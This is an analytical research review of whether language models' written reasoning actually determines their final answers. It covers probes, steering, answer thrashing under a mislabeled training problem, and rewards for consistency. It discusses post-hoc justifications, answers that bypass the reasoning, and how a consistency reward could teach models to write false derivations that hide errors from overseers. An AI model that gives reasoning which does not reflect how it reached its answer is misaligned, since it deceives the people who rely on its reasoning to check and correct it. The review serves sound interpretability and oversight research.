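The probe was nearly perfect on tasks where reasoning barely helped and weakest on logic. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the models work out logic answers during the reasoning. This is plausible, but the pattern is inconsistent. Reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logic, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the most predictable answers. Some of the low probe scores may come from models that were close to guessing, since a probe can't predict random guesses. Gemma 2 2B got only 62% of the logic questions right with or without reasoning.

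To test whether the direction w affects the answer, they added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer for every token the model wrote, pushing the model towards the opposite answer. As a control, they added vectors of the same size in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the control did in every combination of model and task, most clearly in the two largest models.

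GPT-5 mini then judged the reasoning in responses that had switched to a wrong answer. Some supported the new answer with false claims, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others had correct premises but a conclusion that didn't follow. In one problem, a jeep is older than a wagon, and a sports car is older than the jeep. The steered model correctly deduced that the sports car is older than the wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car is the newest.

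In both the sports car and capacitor responses, a sound derivation is followed by an answer that contradicts it. Steering produced this pattern only some of the time. In a random sample of 200 judged responses, 40 had true premises but an unsupported conclusion, 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, and 108 had false premises and an unsupported conclusion.

Cox and colleagues argue that in cases like the sports car, the answer bypassed the written reasoning. However, they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have just pushed it to write "yes" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. The experiment shows that steering along a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the model had already decided by then.

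The results were also much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering hardly beat the random directions. The model's answers may depend more on the written reasoning, or this kind of steering may not work well on it.

Researchers have also looked for an early answer in multiple-choice questions. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found a signal for each option's correctness in the option's last few tokens and the delimiter after it. Steering this signal towards an option made the models write a false justification for that option. Wong and colleagues found a similar signal in models answering without a chain of thought.

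If the model in the capacitor example had reacted to such a signal at A, its derivation would probably have lost a factor of 1,000 and ended in 0.9 mJ. Instead, it correctly derived 0.9 J, which doesn't fit this pattern well. The paper also found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, so its main result may not apply to technical calculations.

### Counting mismatches at each step

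Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, followed nine open-weight models through seven sets of reasoning questions. After each step, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Detectors for five kinds of mismatch recorded 168,302 events:

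| Type of mismatch | What the detector looks for | Share of events (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued writing | The checks disagree, and the signal hardly changes | 58.0 |
| Hidden reasoning | The signal changes sharply, but the stated answer doesn't | 19.9 |
| Contradictory state | The checks disagree with high confidence | 15.5 |
| Silent correction | A run of disagreement ends without a written correction | 5.2 |
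| Premature convergence | The signal settles at least two steps before the text gives the answer | 1.4 |

These percentages are shares of flagged steps, not of responses. A long response can add dozens of events, and one step can trigger several detectors, so the 15.5% doesn't mean that about one response in six contradicted itself. A step can also be flagged as a "contradictory state" when the text doesn't support another answer. For example, a model with a strong signal for C could trigger this detector while it was still writing out ½CV².

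Li and colleagues interpret the largest category as writing that continues after the model has settled on its answer. They tested this by replacing the text of steps flagged only as continued writing. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change, and it fell more when they replaced neighboring or random steps. This is decent evidence that the models could reach the same answers without the flagged steps.

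But the definition of continued writing is broader than this interpretation. It requires only that the two checks disagree and that the signal stays flat, so it also covers steps where the text has already given the right answer but the signal remains weak. This risk applies to Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses the probabilities and whose 5,880 events all fell into this category. Excluding that model lowers the category's share only to 56.5%. The signal was usually strong in the 1,704 steps from this category that Li and colleagues examined more closely, but those are less than 2% of the category, so the share of steps that truly follow a settled answer remains uncertain.

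The logit lens can also lag behind the reasoning. In one problem, Qwen2.5 14B used a standard inequality to show that an expression must be at least 16. The signal for the answer was 0.00 at that step and reached 1.00 only at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum value is 16. The lens apparently detected the model writing the answer rather than inferring it.

One physics example looks like the reverse of the capacitor response. On a GPQA question, Llama 3.1 8B calculated a speed of 0.5 m/s, but the correct value was 1.58 m/s, option B. Throughout the 15 steps, the lens gave B a probability of at least 0.89. Li and colleagues conclude that the model knew the answer while deriving a different one. But a strong preference for the letter B would produce the same result. Shuffling the options would help distinguish these explanations, because a signal for 1.58 m/s should move with the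 value, while a preference for B should stay on B.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared the answer indicated by a model's written reasoning with the answer they could read from the model itself. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. At each point in a trace, they trained a probe to predict the final answer and forced the model to answer. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

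On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the beginning, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarized this by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose. A gap of 0 means that the text and the other method improved at the same rate:

| Model and comparison with the text | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GPQA Diamond |
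|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for DeepSeek-R1. But the measure compares only rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed ahead of the text by a constant amount would also have a gap of 0. The two tests differ in subject and type of reasoning as well as difficulty.

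The comparison between model sizes avoids that last problem because every model answers the same MMLU questions. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the answer became readable later than in DeepSeek-R1. This fits the idea that a model settles early on questions it can already answer and needs the written steps for the others.

To study problems that do require writing, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept only those that a model got wrong without reasoning. They forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, this "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest value of

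pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Every trace has a largest rise, so its size is more informative than its existence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to appear suddenly. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace in that model, but only 13% to 23% of the way through in Gemma 4 26B.

The boundary can come early even when the derivation produced the answer. In the capacitor response, it could fall on the line that reaches 0.9 J, followed by a long check of the units. Only the check would then have come too late to affect the answer.

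Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in competition mathematics traces. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The setup favored keeping the answer when the later numbers were changed, because the model still had an intact calculation to rely on. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, which left no room for a correction. The later text still had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

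They conclude that the model family affects the boundary's position more than difficulty does, but they had excluded every problem that a model could solve without reasoning. One would expect the earliest answers on those problems. So although the result seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, it provides little evidence about the difference between easy questions and long calculations.

Agents that choose actions show a similar pattern. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the typical decision settled 32% of the way through a trace for the shortest quarter of traces and 60% for the longest quarter. Longer traces may reflect harder decisions, but length doesn't measure difficulty directly.

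### A guess to test or a decision to defend?

An early signal for A could be a first guess that the model then tests in its derivation, or a decision that it only defends there. On easy questions, there is good evidence that some reasoning has no effect on the answer. When Boppana and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 what "New World Order" meant, the probe's confidence in B was over 90% from the start. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading didn't change. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below that.

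But a confident probe reading can change. On a question about Python 3, the probe first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. The written derivation then addressed the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Someone who saw the probe at 90% could easily have mistaken that reading for the model's final answer.

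The anachronism questions also show, on a larger scale, that a model can change a highly predictable answer when its written reasoning points to a different one. The probe predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, but 52% to 78% of them changed when Cox and colleagues replaced the correct reasoning with a misleading version.

A model can follow a wrong derivation that it wrote itself. In 10 of Dalton's addition problems, one version of Olmo wrote a wrong solution although it could give the right sum without reasoning. When Dalton gave it each wrong solution again, it repeated the wrong answer all 10 times. It may only have copied the total from the solution, so this doesn't show that it used every step.

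When a model can't do a calculation without writing it out, an early signal is more likely to be a guess. If the model then derives the right value, the written steps have probably supplied information it didn't have before. Li and colleagues seem to have found an exception in ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles. Models got almost none of these right without reasoning, but the signal for the right answer was often strong well before the answer appeared in the text.

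The signal may be misleading here because ProsQA uses invented words that share fragments, such as "impus" and "wumpus", so a token from the right answer could also belong to a wrong one. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces where different answers began with the same token, which avoids one form of this problem.

The capacitor response doesn't quite fit either description. If the model had guessed A and then tested it, the derivation should have changed its answer to C. If it had already settled on A and written the derivation to support it, the derivation should have arrived at 0.9 mJ. An early preference for A could explain the mismatch only if it persisted through a derivation that contradicted it.

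### What would explain a correct derivation with a wrong option

In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied questions about images. For each wrong answer, they measured the model's preference for every option before the reasoning and after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of it. In 33.8% of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the chosen option had taken the lead by the midpoint and kept it. On average, the right option was slightly ahead before the reasoning, but the wrong one had overtaken it by the 25% mark. Many of these errors therefore seem to have developed during the reasoning. Pan and colleagues did not separate correct derivations from wrong ones.

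The same measurements would be more informative on natural mismatches, where a model derives 0.9 J and answers A without a hint or a planted error. Researchers should add a measurement right after the line that reaches 0.9 J and another just before the final letter:

| Explanation | Before the derivation | Right after 0.9 J | Just before the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early decision survives the derivation | A leads | A leads | A leads |
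| The derivation works, then the model slips | Any option may lead | C leads | A leads |
| The model draws an unlikely letter | Any option may lead | C leads | C leads |

The evidence on when the model settles on its answer is mixed. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, the right letter still led after the trace in most of the mismatches under user pressure, so an early decision is unlikely to explain those cases. However, when Claude Opus 4.6 answered a question about an area, the feature for saying 48 was active while the model was still reading the problem.

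To show that an early lead for A caused the wrong answer, the researchers would also need responses to the same question in which the model derived 0.9 J and correctly chose C. If A led just as often at the start of those responses, its early lead couldn't explain why others ended in A.

Researchers could then steer the model away from A only before the derivation, which should correct the answer if an early decision caused the error. They could also steer it only after it writes 0.9 J, which should correct the answer if the error arose at the end. Late steering could also override an early decision, so early steering is the more informative test. The derivation would have to stay the same in both tests, and steering in random directions with equal strength should have little effect.

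## How training on final answers affects the match

A model that leans towards option A before it has derived anything may have learned to do so in training. Developers train many reasoning models with a reward that depends only on the final answer. This could make the derivation match the answer more often, because a sound derivation is a reliable way to reach the right answer, or less often, because a right answer earns the same reward whether or not it follows from the derivation.

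### What an answer-only reward reinforces

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question.
2. A program gives each response a reward R of 1 if its final answer matches the stored label, and 0 otherwise.
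3. The program compares each response with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

   advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

4. Training makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model answers the capacitor question eight times and chooses C four times. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each response that ends in C has an advantage of 1 and each of the others has an advantage of −1.

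A response that derives 0.9 J but answers A gets a reward of −1, so training makes its correct derivation less likely, along with the wrong letter. A response that omits the ½ and reaches 1.8 J but still answers C gets +1, so training reinforces the faulty derivation. If all eight responses are right or all are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Why right answers should favor right reasoning

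These two cases seem to count against answer-only rewards, but they may be too rare to matter. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that the training improves reasoning on average even though only the final answer is graded.

Their argument needs three quantities for a given question. Let p be the share of responses with right reasoning, a the probability of a right answer after right reasoning, and b the probability of a right answer after wrong reasoning. The average reward is then

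m = pa + (1 − p)b

For a large group, the expected advantage of a response with right reasoning is

(a − m) / s = (1 − p)(a − b) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the reward. For a response with wrong reasoning, it is −p(a − b) / s. As long as a is larger than b, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training should make right reasoning more common.

With a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the average reward is 0.55. The reward is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.497. The expected advantage of right reasoning is

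(0.5 × 0.7) / 0.497 ≈ 0.70

and that of wrong reasoning is about −0.70.

Wen and colleagues also compared a 32-billion-parameter math model trained this way with the model it started from. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both correct reasoning and a correct answer. A smaller model judged the reasoning. The trained model did better at every number of attempts. This is decent evidence that answer-only training can improve mathematical reasoning, though it depends on the smaller model's judgments, which the researchers checked by hand on a sample.

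The theorem doesn't say that training removes mismatches. The same numbers give these advantages for individual responses:

| Response | Share of responses (%) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning, right answer | 45 | 0.90 |
| Right reasoning, wrong answer | 5 | −1.11 |
| Wrong reasoning, right answer | 10 | 0.90 |
| Wrong reasoning, wrong answer | 40 | −1.11 |

Training on final answers rewards an answer that matches the derivation when the derivation is right, and one that doesn't when the derivation is wrong. For example, a model that wrongly derives 1.8 J for the capacitor gets no reward for choosing the matching option, B, and full reward for choosing C. This training should therefore discourage the capacitor mismatch, where a wrong answer follows a right derivation, and encourage mismatches where a right answer follows a wrong derivation. The second kind will have fewer chances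 to occur if training also makes wrong derivations rarer.

Multiple-choice questions weaken the argument, because guessing raises b, the chance of a right answer after wrong reasoning. If b were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the expected advantage of right reasoning would fall from 0.70 to 0.52. If a model answered equally well after right and wrong reasoning, a and b would be equal and the reward would not favor right reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that real models fall short of the ideal, in which a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, and that developers often have to train a model on good examples of reasoning first.

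### What happens when the label is wrong

The proof assumes that right reasoning earns the reward more often than wrong reasoning does. A faulty label can reverse this. Suppose the stored answer to the capacitor question is A, 0.9 mJ. A model that derives 0.9 J will rarely choose A, say 5% of the time, whereas one that mishandles the units will choose it more often, say 30% of the time. In the formulas, a and b are now the probabilities of giving the *rewarded* answer, so a = 0.05 and b = 0.3. If half of the derivations are right, the average reward is 0.175, the standard deviation is about 0.38, and the expected advantage of right reasoning is

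(0.5 × −0.25) / 0.38 ≈ −0.33

Training on this question now makes correct reasoning less likely. The theorem can still hold for the rest of the training set, because a and b apply to one question at a time.

A model can earn the faulty reward by writing a false derivation that ends in 0.9 mJ, or by correctly deriving 0.9 J and answering A anyway. Both responses get the same advantage, about 2.2, which is large because few responses in the group earn the reward. In the second case, training reinforces the sound derivation together with the wrong letter, which is the same mismatch as in the capacitor response.

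Training can reinforce the wrong answer only if the model produces it at least once. If every response in the group answered C, they would all get 0 and the faulty label would have no effect.

### The triangle whose area was 24

The response in which Claude Opus 4.6 derived 24 and answered 48 is a real example. As Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model shows, the question asked for the area of a triangle, which the model called S. Its working led to

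−½S = −12

so S = 24. The model first wrote that S was 48, then checked the multiplication and got 24. It went on to announce a final answer of 48 cm². It noticed the error, corrected it, and wrote 48 again, many times over. At one point it wrote, "OK I think a demon has possessed me." Near the end it predicted that it would type 48 in its response.

In one reply, the model multiplies both sides of the equation by −2 and states that S = 24, but then gives the area as 48 cm² in the answer box. Anthropic had also seen this kind of answer thrashing in the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

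To check whether the model had memorized 48 from the faulty training label, Anthropic used two methods:

- An attribution graph, which traces an output back through the internal features that contributed to it, led to the early "say 48" feature.
- An activation oracle, which is a language model that describes another model's activations in words, read a token from the problem statement. Its descriptions included "the standard answer is 48".

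Both methods point to the problem statement, which the model read before doing any algebra. The oracle's description is weaker evidence than the graph because a language model can produce a plausible but inaccurate description, though it seems unlikely to have produced 48 by chance.

The evidence is limited to one transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report switching off the "say 48" feature to see whether the model then answered 24. Anthropic says only that the analysis supports the idea that the model memorized the answer, and that the faulty label "seems to have set up a conflict" with the model's reasoning. It often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels, so there may be other causes. It did not see this kind of distressed behavior in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect such behavior to be common outside training.

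It's also unclear whether the model had "decided" on 48, since a settled answer wouldn't explain why it kept correcting itself. The transcript looks more like a strong tendency to write a particular number wherever the answer belongs, which the model could overcome in the algebra but not in the answer box.

The derivation likely stayed correct, even though a false derivation of 48 would have earned the same reward, partly because the model was trained on a huge number of other algebra problems where sound steps led to rewarded answers. One faulty label can fairly easily teach the model to give a particular answer to one problem, but it would take much more to change how the model multiplies by −2.

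### Thrashing in later models

Thrashing is too rare to explain most mismatches. Anthropic's estimates suggest that it occurred in only a few hundredths of a percent of training transcripts, even for Opus 4.6. When Claude Mythos Preview didn't recover from thrashing, it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list, which fails the task but doesn't give a final answer that conflicts with the derivation.

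The examples from Mythos Preview look less like a clash with a bad label. According to *Answer Thrashing*, an unofficial summary of the card, the model kept writing 81.0 mW instead of the intended 405 or 810 mW. Without the trace, a reader could mistake the power example for a decimal error, since 81.0 and 810 contain the same digits. The thrashing over variable names is better evidence that memorized sequences in general can cause the problem.

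Later cards track a different behavior. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, graders looked for training transcripts in which the model committed to an answer and then changed its mind at least ten times. The rate never exceeded 4% for Opus 5, but had exceeded 10% early in the training of Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are hundreds of times higher than the thrashing estimate because they also cover ordinary indecision. In one transcript, Opus 5 switched 30 times between two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5. It had derived both, so the switching was not a failure to write down what it had derived.

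Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports the lowest rate of repeated reversals among the models it compared. It attributes only about 1% of expressed distress in training to broken or impossible tasks, and the rest to tasks that were hard or hard to verify. The 1% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many labels were wrong, because a problem with a wrong label can look normal, and a model can derive one value and answer with another without expressing distress.

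### Mismatches in models that read images

Researchers have found much higher mismatch rates in models that answer questions about pictures and videos. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about everyday activities filmed from the actor's point of view. The model sees a video of someone's progress so far and chooses the next action from a list. Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy on the hardest set of questions from 31.3% to 46.7%, but the reasoning and the answer were consistent in only 57.9% of responses. In one response, the model suggested moving a golf ball to the tee in its reasoning, but its answer was to hit the ball with the club.

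That 57.9% was measured after training, so it doesn't by itself show that training lowered consistency. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, provide a comparison. They started with a version of the same model that had already learned from written examples of reasoning, and trained it further with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer agreed with its reasoning:

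| Model | MathVista, consistent (%) | MMVU, consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| After GRPO | 81.3 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO with their consistency reward | 87.5 | 82.8 |

MathVista has math questions with images, and MMVU has questions about videos on specialist subjects. The drops of 3.9 and 2.6 points are small. Human experts also found lower consistency after GRPO, but they read only 50 responses from each test, so their figures for MathVista (88% before and 82% after) differ by three responses. This suggests that answer-only training slightly reduced consistency here, but not that it caused most of the mismatches, because about one response in six was already inconsistent before training.

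Huang and colleagues also examined Video-R1-7B, another model trained with a variant of GRPO. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5% had the reverse. The model got 62.9% of these questions right, so about half of its wrong answers came after reasoning that the researchers considered correct. The 18.4% rate is far above the 0.7% or less that Phan and colleagues found for the same mismatch in text-only models on math problems.

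It is also the opposite of what an answer-only reward should produce, because those responses earn nothing. Training may have penalized them without eliminating them, or the reasoning may have been judged too generously. A trace about a video can sound right but miss the detail that separates two options, and it is harder to check than a trace that ends in a number.

Text-only models differ from image models, which is a reason not to apply the image results directly to technical calculations. The R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested learned from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, and they still had that low rate. Chen and colleagues also note that reasoning in image models, unlike in text-only models, doesn't improve in proportion during this training. They think GRPO mainly improved how their model processed the video. If so, the model could often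 choose the right action from the video, whatever it had written, and a and b in the argument above would be close.

### Three ways to reward consistency

If answer-only rewards leave the reasoning unsupervised, an obvious remedy is to add a reward for agreement. The three methods below measure agreement differently.

Chen and colleagues reward responses whose trace predicts the right answer well. They keep a second copy of the model, whose weights slowly follow the main model's. For each response with a right answer, they measure how likely the copy is to give the same answer when given the question, the video and the trace. A response gets a bonus if this likelihood is high compared with the other right responses in its group. They cap the likelihood so that the model doesn't gain from raising it further.

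The copy could often answer from the video alone, but every response in the group has the same video, so the comparison mostly reflects differences between the traces. Accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 46.7% to 53.4% when training included the bonus and left out a penalty that normally keeps the model close to its starting point. Consistency rose by 24.5%, which would bring it to about 82% if that means percentage points.

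In ACRE, a method from Huang and colleagues, the model answers a question, and the researchers then shuffle the options and have it answer again from the same reasoning trace. The model earns the largest bonus if it chooses the same content both times and that content is correct. In the capacitor example, if the model first answers C, 0.9 J, and shuffling moves 0.9 J to B, it must then answer B to be consistent.

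When the answer options are shuffled, a model can easily find its earlier answer from a trace that ends "so the energy is 0.9 J", but a trace that ends "so the answer is C" points to the wrong option. Before GRPO, the model chose the same content after a shuffle on only 31.4% of MMVU questions and 5.9% of the questions in another video test. With four options, random choices would agree 25% of the time, so 5.9% is too low for guessing. The model was probably copying the old letter from its trace.

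GRPO alone raised the MMVU figure from 31.4% to 49.8%, although the judged consistency fell, and ACRE raised it to 74.6%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because judged consistency measures whether the text and the answer agree, while the MMVU figure measures whether the text still leads to the same option when the letters change. ACRE's average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than plain GRPO's on videos and 1.5 points higher on math.

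In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 compare the conclusion of each trace with the final answer. They used about 90,000 of these judgments to train and test a small classifier, which reads the question and the trace and estimates the probability that they support the answer. This probability is used as the consistency reward. The classifier agreed with GPT-5 on 97.3% of puzzle responses in the test data but only 81.0% of math responses.

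Adding the two rewards together causes a problem late in training. By then, the responses in a group often have the same answer, so most of the remaining differences in reward come from consistency. Cao and colleagues therefore calculate a separate advantage for each reward and combine them:

total advantage = α × (task advantage) + β × (consistency advantage)

The task advantage covers the answer and its format. On math and puzzles, it had twice the weight of the consistency advantage for the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study.

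### Where CORA worked and where it failed

Cao and colleagues compared CORA with plain GRPO in four models on five tests. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-5 judged inconsistent, with plain GRPO first and CORA second:

| Test | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (visual perception) | 17.77 → 12.44 | 9.56 → 8.64 | 10.43 → 9.11 | 8.08 → 7.36 |
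| MathVision | 46.96 → 54.78 | 10.76 → 9.71 | 25.52 → 24.95 | 15.80 → 8.28 |
| MathVista | 74.90 → 55.46 | 16.09 → 15.26 | 10.05 → 15.08 | 9.89 → 6.48 |
| PuzzleVQA | 100 → 99.90 | 30.21 → 5.03 | 32.71 → 24.06 | 16.29 → 3.37 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 96.55 → 99.09 | 16.46 → 5.31 | 31.54 → 30.38 | 12.54 → 2.50 |

Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and the largest relative drops were for the two 7B models on puzzles. It rose in the other three, all involving the smaller models. Accuracy rose in 15 comparisons and fell in five. On MathVision, Qwen2-VL-2B became both less consistent and less accurate.

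These rates include more than contradictions, because GPT-5 also counted a response as inconsistent if it couldn't extract an answer from the trace or from the final reply. Qwen2-VL-2B was inconsistent on every PuzzleVQA response, yet it got 51.10% of the questions right. Many of its traces probably reached no answer rather than a different one, and Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning. When a trace reaches no answer, there is little for a consistency reward to measure.

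The MathVision results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are also hard to interpret. The main results give an inconsistency rate of 15.80% after plain GRPO, but a separate breakdown of responses gives 60.72%. The main results may leave out unreadable responses that the breakdown includes. The researchers limited math responses to 512 tokens, which is short for competition problems, so many responses may have ended before giving an answer. This would also explain why the model scored only 12.99% on MathVision, below all three other models, including the one with 2 billion parameters. If so, some of CORA's gain on this test could come from finishing more responses within the token limit.

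PuzzleVQA is cleaner, since the two sets of figures nearly agree:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on PuzzleVQA | Plain GRPO (%) | CORA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, right answer | 62.55 | 73.55 |
| Consistent, wrong answer | 20.95 | 22.65 |
| Inconsistent, right answer | 12.90 | 2.85 |
| Inconsistent, wrong answer | 3.60 | 0.95 |

After training with plain GRPO, more than three-quarters of the inconsistent responses had the right answer. More generally, Cao and colleagues found that when the trace and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the trace. This fits the prediction that rewarding only the final answer encourages right answers after wrong derivations. Inconsistency persisted throughout their training runs and often increased.

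CORA removed most of these cases, so more of the model's right answers had traces that agreed with them. The total share of right answers hardly changed, rising from 75.45% to 76.40%.

Two further comparisons show that greater consistency doesn't always bring higher accuracy. When the researchers simply added the rewards, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell to 0.55%, but accuracy was slightly lower than with plain GRPO. When they replaced the classifier with GPT-4o-mini, inconsistency on CVBench was lower than with CORA (5.95% against 7.36%), but accuracy was also lower (75.32% against 78.24%). The share of responses that were consistent but wrong was also higher than with CORA (22.14% against 18.95%).

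GPT-5's judgments were also used both to train the classifier and to measure the results. Part of the improvement could therefore come from traces whose conclusions are written in a form GPT-5 recognizes.

### Better reasoning or better-matched text?

A model can earn a consistency reward either by basing its answer on its derivation or by selecting an answer first and writing a derivation that leads to it. The PuzzleVQA results fit either explanation.

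The classifier in CORA can't distinguish them because it reads only the finished text. The other two methods come closer, since they check what a model answers when given the trace. But they test whether the trace is enough to produce the answer, and a derivation written to justify that answer would also be enough. In ACRE, a model could ignore the trace, solve the question again from the image, and still get the full bonus by giving the same correct answer both times.

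The difference matters most when something other than the derivation is wrong. Consider the triangle again, with its faulty label of 48, and add a consistency bonus c that is smaller than the reward for the answer:

| Response | Answer reward | Consistency bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 24, answers 24 | 0 | c | c |
| Derives 24, answers 48 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Falsely derives 48, answers 48 | 1 | c | 1 + c |

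The false derivation now receives the highest reward. In *GRPO-CARE*, the honest response in the first row would get no reward, because only answers that match the label are eligible for the bonus. With an answer-only reward, Claude Opus 4.6 left a visible contradiction that led Anthropic's researchers to discover the bad label. A consistency reward could have removed the contradiction while keeping the wrong answer. None of the three studies tested this, but it follows from how the rewards work.

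To find out what a consistency reward changes, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with an answer-only reward and one with the consistency reward added. They would then test both copies on new calculation questions in three ways. They would measure how often the derivation and the answer agree, using a judge that played no part in training. They would edit derivations in the way described for the capacitor lookup. And they would add a hint that favors a wrong option. Compared with the answer-only copy, the copy with the consistency reward should behave like this:

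| Test | If the derivation has more control over the answer | If the model fits its text to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on ordinary questions | Higher | Higher |
| Edited derivation leads to 1.8 J | Answers B more often | Answers B about as often |
| Hint favors A, 0.9 mJ | More often derives 0.9 J and answers C | More often derives 0.9 mJ and answers A |

Published work on these rewards reports only the first of the three rows, which can't distinguish between the explanations. The second row isn't sufficient either, because a model might learn to copy the last value in any derivation. It would then follow edits perfectly while still skewing its own derivations towards an answer it favored from the start. The hint would reveal this, because it shows whether the bias has moved from the answer into the derivation.

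The researchers could also recreate the triangle case on purpose by mislabeling a small share of the training questions. If a consistency reward improves reasoning, both copies should still derive the true values on those questions. If it only improves the match, the copy trained with it should start writing derivations that end in the wrong label, and someone who checked only for mismatches would find fewer mismatches.
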